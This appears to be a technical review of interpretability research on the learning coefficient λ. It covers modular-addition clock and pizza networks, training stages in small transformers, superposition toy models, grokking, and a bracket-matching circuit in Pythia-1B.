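sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb.

It then gives each candidate answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest for the correct sum.

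The *pizza* algorithm instead takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle, which is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, like a cut across a pizza. The factor in front can be negative, so the midpoint may lie on either side of the centre. The network has to find the direction of the line without regard to the side, and doubling the angle achieves this because opposite directions then coincide. Absolute values are enough for an approximate doubling, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The final score for c is

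|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

On an ordinary clock face with k = 1, the numbers 10 and 3 lie at 300° and 90°. The clock algorithm adds these angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between the two positions, which lies at 15° and 0.26 from the centre, and doubles its angle to get 30°. For 1 + 0, the midpoint is also at 15° but 0.97 from the centre, so the pizza algorithm gives the correct answer a much higher score than it does for 10 + 3.

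The pizza algorithm fails for opposite numbers. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoints of 9 and 3 and of 8 and 2 both lie at the centre, although the sums are 0 and 10. No two numbers are exactly opposite when p = 59, but some are nearly so. The networks compensate by using several circles with different values of k, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% for three circles.

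### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues first compared two one-layer transformers, using two measures that distinguished them. One transformer had constant attention, so it always gave the two numbers equal weight. The other could learn its attention, which allows it to multiply.

| Measure | Constant attention (pizza) | Learned attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
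| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

*Gradient symmetricity* measures how similarly the score of an answer responds to small changes in E_a and in E_b. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two vectors, so the same small change to either has the same effect. In the clock algorithm, each vector multiplies the other, so the effects generally differ.

*Distance irrelevance* is higher when the score of the correct answer depends less on a − b. It is low for the pizza algorithm because that algorithm's scores include the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. After isolating single circles in the constant-attention network, Zhong and colleagues found that the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

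Gradient symmetricity is partly a weight-space measurement, because the vector for each number is also a row of the network's weights. It records how one output, for one pair of inputs, responds to a small change in particular weights. The network's sensitivity to its weights can therefore differ between the algorithms when it is measured for single inputs and specific groups of weights, but λ does not keep that level of detail.

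Which algorithm a network learned depended on its architecture. Zhong and colleagues varied the proportions of constant and learned attention and found a fairly sharp boundary between the two algorithms. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm, and those with mostly learned attention tended to learn the clock. In wider networks, the boundary lay at a larger share of learned attention. Some networks may have used the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that solved the task had circular embeddings, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms used by the rest largely unexplained.

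### One algorithm or two

Later work questions whether the clock and the pizza are separate algorithms. Zhong and colleagues checked the angle doubling by listing the outputs of the network's ReLU layer for all inputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that this check treats the layer as a black box, so it confirms what the layer computes without explaining how.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* finds the same scheme in published clock and pizza networks. Each group of neurons responds to numbers at roughly regular intervals. In one group of the pizza network, for example, a neuron that responds strongly to *a* also responds strongly to *a* + 4 and *a* − 4. Such a group narrows the answer to evenly spaced candidates, and several groups with different spacings together identify the answer. The paper compares this to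 the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders under several divisions.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the two architectures use the same algorithm and equivalent representations. They start from the observation that the input to a typical neuron in the first ReLU layer has the form

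cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are fixed angles for that neuron. If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the inputs to the whole group depend only on E_a + E_b. They form a filled disc, as the pizza algorithm requires. If φ and ψ vary independently, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring, which keeps a and b separate. The circle of the clock algorithm cannot arise at this stage in either case.

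An examination of the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published found the pizza's disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation within a group of neurons. Across hundreds of new networks, φ and ψ were usually close to equal with either kind of attention. The torus appeared in networks of another design, which concatenate the two vectors instead of adding them.

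Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' results are good evidence against the idea that networks with learned attention carry out the clock algorithm, but they don't show that these networks are identical inside to those with constant attention. The researchers measured a statistical distance between the groups of networks. For the inputs that make neurons respond most strongly, the distance between constant and learned attention was only 0.03, compared with 0.29 for the most different pair of designs. For average gradient symmetricity, it was 0.77, compared with 1.38. They found that neither of Zhong and colleagues' measures always separates the two kinds of attention, although gradient symmetricity clearly differs between the groups. They also report that some neurons in the learned-attention networks respond to a + b directly, because the attention layer acts as a weak source of multiplication.

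The remaining disagreement is largely about the level of description. As pure procedures, the clock and the pizza are different algorithms because they compute different intermediate quantities. The trained networks, however, seem to use mostly the same method and to differ in how much multiplication their attention performs. To test whether λ distinguishes the two algorithms, researchers would first have to decide which networks count as examples of each.

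### Coefficients for modular addition

No published study appears to compare λ for clock and pizza networks. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, a hackathon project from October 2023, reports the closest measurements. The estimated λ grew in proportion to p for networks that had learned to add, and roughly with the square of p for networks that had to memorize a random table of answers. The estimates therefore separated networks that learned a rule from networks that memorized.

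The estimates were much less sensitive to differences among the networks that had learned to add. With p = 53, the networks used four to seven circles, but their estimates were all within about 10% of one another. The project did not classify its networks as clocks or pizzas.

Exact formulas exist for a simpler kind of network. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives λ for networks with one layer of K squaring units that learn modular addition. At a typical solution, and as long as K is not too large,

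λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

With p = 59, each hidden unit adds 88 to λ, whatever combination of inputs it responds to. The formula assumes that the units have no special relation to one another, and the paper notes that λ may be lower if they do. Networks that have learned to add have highly regular units, so the formula may not apply to them exactly.

A direct comparison between the published clock and pizza networks would be hard to interpret. The weights that normally determine where a head attends can add to λ when attention is learned, but they add nothing when attention is constant, because they then have no effect on the output. The two networks could therefore have different coefficients merely because more weights affect the output in one of them. A fairer test would use networks of the same width and the same mixture of constant and learned attention, close to the boundary that Zhong and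 colleagues found. One could first classify these networks by gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, then compare λ between groups with the same weight space.

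## Experiments that follow the learning coefficient through training

The comparisons so far concern networks that have finished training. Researchers can also save a network's weights at intervals during training, estimate λ at each checkpoint and look for changes. The weight space stays the same throughout a run, so differences in architecture can't explain what they find. The free energy formula suggests that some changes may be abrupt, because the Bayesian posterior can jump to a region with lower loss and higher λ as the amount of data grows. Experiments have to show whether gradient descent makes similar jumps, and whether new internal structure forms when it does.

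### Stages in two small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked λ in two transformers. One was a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million weights, which learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text. The other was a regression model with about 50,000 weights, which read examples of a linear function and predicted its next value. The function changed with every sequence, so the model had to infer it from the examples, which is called in-context learning.

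Hoogland and colleagues smoothed each λ curve and placed a stage boundary wherever it levelled off. The boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and how flat the curve must be to count as level. Once these are set, a program can find the boundaries without further judgement. The researchers then searched each stage for changes in the model's behaviour or structure. In the table, LM stands for the language model and LR for the regression model.

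| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in λ | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | predicts from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | uses token positions and learns common short sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | two heads attend increasingly to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | induction heads form |
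| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | nothing significant found |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | predicts zero, the best guess without context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | learns from the examples in the sequence |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | gets worse on unusually large inputs; many weights in the last normalization layer fall to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | the same changes continue and spread to earlier layers |
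| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | nothing significant found |

Eight of the ten stages had a match. Five language models with different random seeds all went through LM1 to LM4, and five regression models all went through LR1 to LR5. In the regression model, λ revealed all four stage boundaries, while the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian showed only one.

The two stages without a match are hard to dismiss in one case and easy in the other. LM5 takes up two thirds of the language model's training, and the loss falls almost twice as much as in LM3, so the model was presumably learning something that the researchers' measures did not detect. In LR5, λ rises by only 3.56, while repeated estimates at the same checkpoint typically vary by about 4.2. (Hoogland and colleagues reuse the same random numbers at every checkpoint, which removes some of this noise from the differences.)

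Even where a boundary matched a change, it did not always mark the start of that change. An induction circuit needs a head in the first layer that attends to the previous token and a head in the second layer that uses the result. According to Hoogland and colleagues, the heads that later formed this circuit had already begun to connect in LM2, before the model's outputs or attention patterns measurably changed.

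The direction of the change is also hard to interpret. λ fell slightly while the circuit's first-layer heads were forming and rose while its second-layer heads were forming. In the regression model, λ may have fallen in LR3 and LR4 partly because the output stops responding to many other weights once many normalization weights are zero. But the free energy argument was about increases in λ, and there is still no full theory of decreases. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the argument to networks that learn by trial and error, where it also predicts a progression from simple policies to complex ones.

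The learning coefficient λ is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at a minimum. Hoogland and colleagues get stable estimates by pulling the sampler strongly toward the current weights, but they have no theory of why this works.

### Attention heads with different histories

Wang and colleagues used refined coefficients to find which parts of such a language model were changing. They estimated λ for each of its sixteen attention heads throughout training. The curves were similar at first and then separated. A standard clustering algorithm applied to the curves sorted the heads into groups that matched their types.

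The names of the head types came from other methods. Wang and colleagues identified previous-token and current-token heads from their attention patterns, and induction heads with a criterion from earlier circuit work by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. They called all the other heads multigram heads, because removing one mostly harmed the prediction of multigrams, common combinations of tokens that need not be adjacent. The clustering is good evidence that heads with different functions develop differently, but it doesn't identify those functions on its own.

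How each head's coefficient changed during training mattered more than its final value, and Wang and colleagues say they could not have clustered the heads without seeing this change. The final values did carry some information about complexity. In the second layer, heads with higher coefficients tended to have memorized more multigrams, while those with lower ones tended to follow simple rules, such as continuing a repeated sequence or closing a bracket. But a low coefficient doesn't indicate which of these rules a head follows.

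In one case, refined coefficients led Wang and colleagues to a circuit that nobody had described. They recomputed each head's λ on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can produce only fairly simple multigrams. From about LM3 onward, these values fell relative to those on ordinary text. This was surprising for the first-layer multigram heads, because ablation showed they were still involved in predicting multigrams. The researchers suspected that these heads had started passing information to the second layer, where other heads used it to predict more complex patterns.

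They tested this on a second-layer head that helps close brackets. Ablating the head sharply raised the loss on closing brackets. They then kept the head and altered only the information it received from the first-layer multigram heads. For nested brackets, the loss rose at about the time they had predicted. For unnested brackets, this intervention raised the loss during LM4 but had little effect by the end of training.

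This is the strongest result in favour of λ as a research tool, since the coefficients suggested where to look and which data to use. Establishing that the first-layer heads were supplying information to the second-layer head still required interventions on the activations.

### A toy model with known solutions

In a language model nobody knows the exact value of λ or has a complete list of the solutions. The toy model of superposition comes much closer to providing both. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, which can work if the features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, study a version with six features and two hidden dimensions. Exactly one feature is present in each input, with a strength between 0 and 1, and the network must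 reproduce the input. It computes

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W has two rows and six columns. Each column is an arrow in the plane that represents one feature.

In one solution, the six arrows point to the corners of a regular hexagon. Each has length 1.32, and each bias is −0.62. If the first feature has strength 1, its own output is 1.32² − 0.62, or about 1.13. The two neighbouring arrows are 60 degrees away, so their outputs are 0.87 − 0.62 = 0.25. The other three outputs would be negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero. The network therefore recovers the feature approximately, with some interference from its neighbours.

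Other solutions have fewer arrows. Chen and colleagues give exact learning coefficients for three arrangements, all points where the loss has zero slope.

| Arrangement | Features with an arrow | Output for the sixth feature | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | five | always 0 | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon with a positive sixth bias | five | always 1/12 | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | six | depends on the input | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

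The last two arrangements have the same λ even though one represents five features and the other represents six. Here λ is half the number of constrained directions in weight space. The network has 18 weights, two for each arrow and one for each bias. Rotating all the arrows together does not change its output, so at most 17 directions are constrained. The hexagon constrains all 17, which gives λ = 17/2. In the plain pentagon, the sixth arrow can move a little and its bias can take any negative value, so three more directions are free and λ = 14/2. In the other pentagon, the sixth arrow must be exactly zero and its bias must equal 1/12, the average strength of the sixth feature over all inputs, so all 17 directions are constrained and λ is again 17/2.

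An increase of 1.5 in λ from the plain pentagon could therefore mean that the network has learned to represent a sixth feature, or that it has learned a better constant guess for a feature it still ignores. The loss falls by 0.0206 in the first case and by 0.0069 in the second, so someone who knew the possible solutions could tell them apart by their losses, but anyone else would have to look at the arrows.

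The toy model can also be used to test the free energy formula directly. The formula predicts that the posterior should move from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 601 examples, and Chen and colleagues observed the change between 600 and 700 when they sampled the posterior. The loss and λ alone would put the change near 445. The prior accounts for the difference, because it favours small weights and therefore the pentagon.

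With 1,000 training examples, the hexagon already has the highest posterior probability, but no gradient descent run moved from the pentagon to the hexagon. Some runs did move from the plain pentagon to the one with the positive bias. Chen and colleagues started their networks near a square arrangement to encourage transitions, but only about a quarter of 30 runs had one. When a transition occurred, the loss fell and the estimated λ rose. In *toy models of superposition 2*, Neubauer and Assis reproduced Chen and colleagues' results and also estimated λ at many other levels of sparsity.

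### Twenty seeds and a control without a transition

In 2026, one researcher informally tested whether λ detects circuit formation and posted the results on an online forum. The researcher used a similar toy model with two hidden dimensions and 20 random seeds. The event to detect was a sudden rise in the effective rank of W, roughly the number of dimensions the arrows use, from about 1.81 to 2.00. Only about a quarter of the runs showed the textbook pattern of a plateau followed by a jump. In runs with a clean jump, λ was consistently higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run.

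λ was less helpful for dating the features. They emerged early, at around step 700, but the effect on λ came late, with the jump in rank, so a date based on λ would have been much too late.

The test also included a control at a sparsity of 0.3, where sparsity is the probability that a feature is absent. At this sparsity, the network represents only two features, one for each dimension, and goes through no transition. Yet λ drifted about three times as much over training as it did at a sparsity of 0.7. A large change in the estimate is therefore not enough to show that a circuit has formed.

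This was one person's study of a tiny model, and only about five of the 20 seeds gave clean runs. The control may also exaggerate the problem. At a sparsity of 0.3, each feature is present 70% of the time instead of 30%, so each weight affects more of the inputs and the loss is probably steeper. As in the bracket experiments, steeper directions add more to a sampled estimate even if the exact coefficient is the same. Part of the threefold difference could therefore come from the estimator, which would still be a problem for anyone who used the size of the drift to detect circuits.

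Variation between seeds may matter less in larger networks. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) examines toy models with up to 10,000 features and 200 hidden dimensions. In the settings it repeats with ten seeds, the loss and the overall degree of representation hardly vary. But these are totals over thousands of features, so they could be similar across seeds even if individual features were arranged differently.

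### Grokking as a move to lower λ

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but performs badly on new data for a long time before abruptly improving. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* explains this as a move from a region of weight space where the network has memorized the training examples to one where it has learned the general rule. Training loss is close to zero in both regions. If the general solution has the lower learning coefficient λ, the Bayesian posterior gives it more probability, but the theory doesn't determine when gradient descent will reach it.

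For the squaring networks discussed earlier, with K units that learn to add modulo p, the paper also derives a coefficient for the early part of training, when the output weights fit the training examples while the input weights hardly change. Treating the input weights as frozen gives

λ = ½ · p · min(l, K),

where l is the number of dimensions that the activities of randomly initialized units can span. For the widths of interest, this lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2. Late in training, when all the weights have adapted, the formula is the one already given, λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

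These formulas do not by themselves predict a fall. The paper's main experiment uses p = 53 and K = 1,024 units, which gives an early value between about 2,800 and 27,100 and a late value of about 80,900. The paper notes that the late formula should count only the distinct units that the solution effectively uses. The late value would fall below the top of the early range if the network used 343 units or fewer. The early formula also leaves out every direction that involves the input weights, so the full network's coefficient at the memorizing solution could be higher than the formula gives.

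Averaged over 100 seeds, the estimated λ rose to a peak and then declined, while accuracy on the training data stayed the same and accuracy on new data rose sharply. The estimate used only training data, so in this setting λ indicated generalization without a test set. The trace of the Hessian behaved similarly until accuracy on new data levelled off, after which the trace increased while λ continued to fall. The paper interprets this as a further simplification of the network's internal representation, but bases this interpretation on the two curves, not on an examination of the hidden units.

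The final λ grew in proportion to both p and K, as the late formula predicts. The growth with p agrees with *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, whose estimates were within a factor of two of the theoretical value for an idealized network. Linear growth with K is compatible with idle units, because they can raise λ too, as the linear networks showed. It therefore doesn't establish the conclusion the basin-selection paper draws from it, that a wide network is more than a small one with redundant units added. Here, a unit whose p output weights are all zero adds about p/2 to λ, as long as its possible effects on the output are independent of the other units', while a working unit adds (3p − 1)/2. With p = 53, these contributions are 26.5 and 79, so only the slope of the growth with K could rule out idle units.

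### Identifying what changed

In all of these experiments, λ helped show when something was changing, and the researchers used other evidence to work out what was changing.

| Network | Signal in λ | Evidence that identified the change |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformers | levelling off between stages | statistics of common token sequences, attention scores from earlier work on induction heads, tests with position information removed |
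| Individual attention heads | curves that separate during training | attention patterns, ablation, changes to the information passed between heads |
| Toy model of superposition | jumps between plateaus | a list of known solutions and inspection of the 18 weights |
| Modular addition | a peak followed by a fall | accuracy on new data |

The toy model needed the least extra work because its weights are few enough to draw. The evidence for modular addition is the least specific about internals, because accuracy on new data shows that a network has learned to add but not whether it uses the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm or something else.

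A rise or fall in λ also has no fixed meaning. λ rose when induction heads formed in the language model. *Measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers* (2024) reports that in a small transformer that learned to sort, λ fell as the model found more structured solutions, for example when its heads specialized. Researchers can still use changes in λ to choose which checkpoints to examine, which saves effort when a run has thousands of them. In large models, they must first make sure that the change comes from the network and not from drift in the sampler.

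*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that for nearly all of this evidence, researchers detected transitions and matched them to known events after training had ended. Nobody has yet used λ to predict a transition before it happened.

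## A test against a known circuit in a pretrained language model

Researchers can start with a circuit that interventions have already established and check whether weight-space measurements agree with it. This is a stricter test than matching changes in λ to their causes afterwards. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ran such a test in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, using Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights and 154 released training checkpoints.

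### The bracket circuit

The task is to continue strings of nested brackets of up to four types, such as `( { } [`. The next closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed bracket, here `[`. The standard algorithm keeps a stack, an ordered list of the unclosed brackets. It adds each opening bracket to the top and removes the top one at each closing bracket, so the top bracket always determines which closing bracket is allowed.

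Pythia-1B predicts closing brackets only moderately well. With four types of bracket, its most probable next token was the right closing bracket at 59.5% of the scored positions. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal there too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it gave the right one the highest probability 86% of the time.

The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP (a block that transforms the activations at each position separately), for 144 components in total. Ji and colleagues looked for the circuit without using loss geometry. They ablated each component in turn by setting its output to zero. They also restored components one by one to an ablated model until it regained 80% of its contrast, which is how much higher it scores the right closing bracket than a wrong one. They then used probes, attention patterns and patching to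 assign roles to 26 components.

| Stage | Components | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the first layer's MLP and all eight of its heads | encode the current bracket |
| 2 | five MLPs and three heads in the next five layers | update the stack |
| 3 | five later heads | read the type of the top bracket |
| 4 | one MLP | convert the type into a closing bracket |
| 5 | the last three MLPs | adjust the final prediction |

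To test these roles, they fitted a 24-dimensional subspace of the activations that encodes which type of bracket occupies each of six places in the stack. Removing this subspace from the outputs of the eight stage 2 components lowered accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same dimension left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is strong evidence that the model uses the stack directions. The account of the circuit is still incomplete, because the model kept only 76% of its contrast when 24 components could write only along directions for the token, the stack, the position and the answer.

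### Counting constrained directions

To measure the geometry, Ji and colleagues changed the weights of one component at a time and computed the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the checkpoint's predictions and the altered model's. They expressed each change relative to the typical size of the weights in the same matrix. Like the behavioural loss of Bushnaq and colleagues, the divergence is zero at the checkpoint, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum, even mid-training.

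For small changes, the divergence is about ½ Σ μᵢuᵢ², where the μᵢ are the eigenvalues of the component's Fisher matrix and uᵢ is the distance moved along the i-th eigenvector. Write τ for the inverse temperature, which was nβ before, and r for the radius within which the posterior keeps the weights, so that γ = 1/r². The posterior then gives uᵢ a variance of r²/(1 + τr²μᵢ). If we multiply this by ½μᵢ to get the mean loss, then by τ as in the estimator for λ, and add up the directions, we get

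q = ½ Σᵢ τr²μᵢ / (1 + τr²μᵢ).

Each direction contributes between 0 and ½, depending on how its curvature compares with 1/(τr²).

| Curvature μ | Contribution at τr² = 10 | at τr² = 10⁴ | at τr² = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.0005 | 0.25 | 0.495 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.000005 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

At τr² = 10⁴, a direction with μ = 1 contributes almost ½ and one with μ = 10⁻⁶ contributes about 0.005, so about a hundred weak directions contribute as much as one strong direction. A direction can be weak because it hardly matters on any input or, as with the almost nested strings, because it matters only on rare inputs. For example, a direction with a curvature of 1 at one scored position in a million and zero elsewhere has μ = 10⁻⁶.

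When τr² is small, q is close to ½τr² Σμᵢ, which is proportional to the Fisher trace (the sum of the eigenvalues). When τr² is large, q becomes a count of constrained directions. If a component had some clearly used directions and no weak ones, q would level off at half the number of used directions, which would be the component's λ. In Pythia-1B, q never levels off, so λ itself can't be read off at any temperature. Between 10⁴ and 10⁶, q grows about fourfold for every tenfold increase in τr², and beyond 10⁶ it grows even faster.

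The trace and the count can respond differently when a component becomes more important. Ji and colleagues give the example of a single weight θ = 1 that contributes sθ to an output with unit Gaussian noise. Setting θ to zero changes the prediction by a divergence of s²/2, but λ is 1/2 for every s above zero. If s doubles, the trace quadruples, while a count already near 1/2 hardly changes.

### Changes in curvature and changes in causal effect

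Ji and colleagues estimated the Fisher eigenvalues of all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints. They measured a component's causal effect as the divergence that results from setting its output to zero. To test whether the geometry and the causal effect change at the same times, they used rank correlations between neighbouring checkpoints, adjusting for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The table gives medians over components. The second and third rows also adjust for the Fisher trace.

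| Geometric measure | With the component's own effect | With the typical component's effect | Own effect, 26 circuit components | Own effect, 118 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Count at τr² = 10⁶ | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Curvature when scaling the whole output | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The Fisher trace had a correlation of 0.51 with the ablation effect. The correlation was positive in 97% of the components, and an independent set of strings gave a similar result. But a component's trace tracked the median ablation effect across the whole model almost as closely as it tracked the component's own effect, so most of the agreement is a trend that the components share. Some of it is specific to each component, because pairing a component's trace with the effect of another component chosen at random lowered the correlation to 0.26.

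The count at high τr² is much more specific to each component, but for the components in the circuit the correlation is only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components gain influence mainly along directions that are already constrained, as in the example with s. Someone using the count to tell when the bracket circuit was growing would miss most of the growth.

The third measure is close to being an ablation itself, which makes its correlation of 0.97 less impressive. It records how strongly the predictions curve when one multiplies the component's output by 1 + g for a small g, and zero-ablation is the case g = −1. The correlation shows that small and complete ablations give similar results about when a component matters. When the adjustments included this measure, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining association with the causal effect (0.07).

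A component's trace can also change because other parts of the network change. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models that combined weights from two checkpoints, and used them to divide each change in the trace among three sources. The weights that process the component's output accounted for 44% of the change, the earlier layers that supply its input for 35%, and its own weights for 21%. Late in training, the traces rose even though the changes in the components' own weights would have lowered them by themselves. A rise in a head's Fisher trace is therefore weak evidence that the head has learned something new.

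### Natural text and the choice of units

At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues also estimated q by sampling at τr² = 10 and ranked the 144 components by the estimate. On the synthetic strings, this ranking had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the ranking by causal effect. It was also almost identical to the ranking by Fisher trace (0.997), as the formula predicts at such a low τr², so the agreement with causal effect is evidence for the usefulness of curvature rather than of λ.

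On brackets in natural text, the correlation between the sampled estimate and the causal effect fell to 0.16, and among attention heads alone it was slightly negative. The natural sample contained only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic one, and the researchers had not identified the circuit on natural text. A noisy sample is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because each measure ranked components fairly similarly on the two kinds of text (0.61 for the sampled estimate and 0.67 for the causal effect).

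The result also depends on the units used to measure changes in the weights. When Ji and colleagues let every weight vary by the same absolute amount instead of in proportion to its matrix, the correlations rose to 0.86 on synthetic strings and 0.56 on natural text. This also changed the overall size of the perturbations, so the units may not explain the whole increase. The exact λ would be the same in either set of units, but nobody can measure it here.

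Ablation is also an imperfect standard of comparison. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared two ways of zeroing a head on a copying task, one naive and one corrected. The two methods' effects were almost uncorrelated (0.06), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Ji and colleagues used a method equivalent to the corrected one, and on synthetic strings they got the same 0.64 when they replaced outputs with their averages instead of zero.

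### Eight heads that can stand in for one another

Redundant components are difficult for any method that examines one component at a time. Suppose two weights a and b, both equal to 1, produce the output a + b − ab. The output stays at 1 if either weight is set to zero, but falls to 0 if both are. With u = a − 1 and v = b − 1, the squared error is u²v², which is zero along the two crossing lines u = 0 and v = 0. Each weight alone has a learning coefficient of λ = 0, but the pair has λ = 1/2 and multiplicity m = 2. The exact joint coefficient therefore reveals a dependence that single ablations, single coefficients and the Fisher matrix do not.

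The eight heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B are a real case of redundancy. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces correlated with changes in the sum of their individual ablation effects (0.71), but not with changes in the effect of removing all eight heads together (0.03). The first correlation uses divergence to measure the effect of ablation, while the second uses the loss of contrast. When both use contrast, the correlations are 0.22 and 0.03, a smaller difference in the same direction.

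The table compares joint and single ablations at four points in training. The last column shows how far the sampled estimate for all eight heads together is below the sum of their separate estimates.

| Training step | Loss of contrast, all eight heads removed | Sum of losses, one head removed at a time | Joint estimate below the sum by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 | 1.7% |
| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 | 2.1% |
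| 64,000 | 2.79 | 0.70 | not measured |
| 143,000 | 1.56 | 1.33 | 5.8% |

At step 32,000, removing any one of the heads does little but removing all of them is very harmful, so the heads are almost perfectly redundant. Most of this redundancy is gone by the end of training. The joint estimate does not reflect this change. Its difference from the sum of the single-head estimates is within the sampling error when redundancy is greatest, and larger when redundancy is small. This is because the formula makes the estimate nearly proportional to the Fisher trace at τr² = 10, and the trace of a group is always the sum of its members' traces. For a quadratic loss at any temperature, the joint estimate cannot exceed the sum of the single-head estimates, whereas removing redundant heads together causes more harm than the total from removing each alone.

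Ji and colleagues found a small signal with a more elaborate measure, which records how changing one component's output alters the model's response to changing another's. Over 43 pairs of components in the circuit, this measure's correlation with the nonadditive part of the effect of ablating both components was between 0.14 and 0.16 on three independent sets of strings, compared with 0.05 for control pairs. They had to choose the pairs beforehand, using what they already knew about the circuit.

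The effect of removing the eight heads also depends on how they are removed. In a separate test at the final checkpoint, setting their outputs to zero lowered the contrast by 1.78, but replacing the outputs with their averages at each position lowered it by only 0.14. On synthetic strings, these heads therefore contribute mostly a fixed output at each position, which later layers depend on.

### How far the sampler moves the weights

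Ji and colleagues confined their main measurements to a region where the model's predictions hardly change, with a divergence of at most 0.02 and a change in accuracy of at most two percentage points. They set this limit because the usual sampler leaves the region when run in the usual way.

In a first sweep, they used plain Langevin dynamics with very weak localization. In a sample of these chains, the weights typically moved by 4.76 times their normal size. With all the weights free to move, the loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56, close to the 10.83 of a uniform guess over the model's 50,304 tokens. The noise alone accounts for such distances. Each step adds a random change with variance η to every weight, so after s steps the noise has a standard deviation of about √(ηs). For one attention head, η was 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ and s was 160, which gives 0.063, larger than a typical weight.

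With the standard software library's settings, including γ = 100, the chains still moved the weights by about three to seven times their normal size, and none stayed in the region. Most of the estimates were negative because the downhill steps fine-tuned the model on the sampled strings and pushed the loss below its starting value. To keep the displacement near 5% of a typical weight, γ has to be about 700,000. The pull toward the trained weights is then so strong that the loss has almost no effect on the chain, which just samples the prior, a Gaussian centered on those weights. Averaging the loss over that Gaussian gives the Fisher trace again, not a count of constrained directions.

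Ji and colleagues therefore drew weights from Gaussian distributions of known radius, discarded the draws outside the region and reweighted the rest by their loss. For high values of τ, they put the estimated eigenvalues into the formula for q. The formula is very accurate inside the region, where the median correction for everything beyond quadratic curvature was 0.03% of the estimate at τr² = 10⁴. The estimator was meant to capture the degeneracy that the Fisher matrix misses, but here it adds almost nothing to that matrix.

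This finding doesn't invalidate every published estimate. *From Global to Local* tested five samplers on deep linear networks, whose exact coefficients are known. Samplers that adapt the step size to each weight recovered the coefficients over a wide range of settings, though this doesn't guarantee accuracy on transformers. Plain Langevin dynamics was accurate on average only at step sizes where many of its estimates diverged. On an attention head in a small language model, the plain sampler could return plausible but wrong values without warning, whereas one of the adaptive samplers failed visibly. Ji and colleagues demonstrated the drift with the plain sampler, whereas *Compressibility Measures Complexity* used an adaptive one on larger Pythia models. It remains unclear how far an adaptive sampler would move the weights of Pythia-1B.

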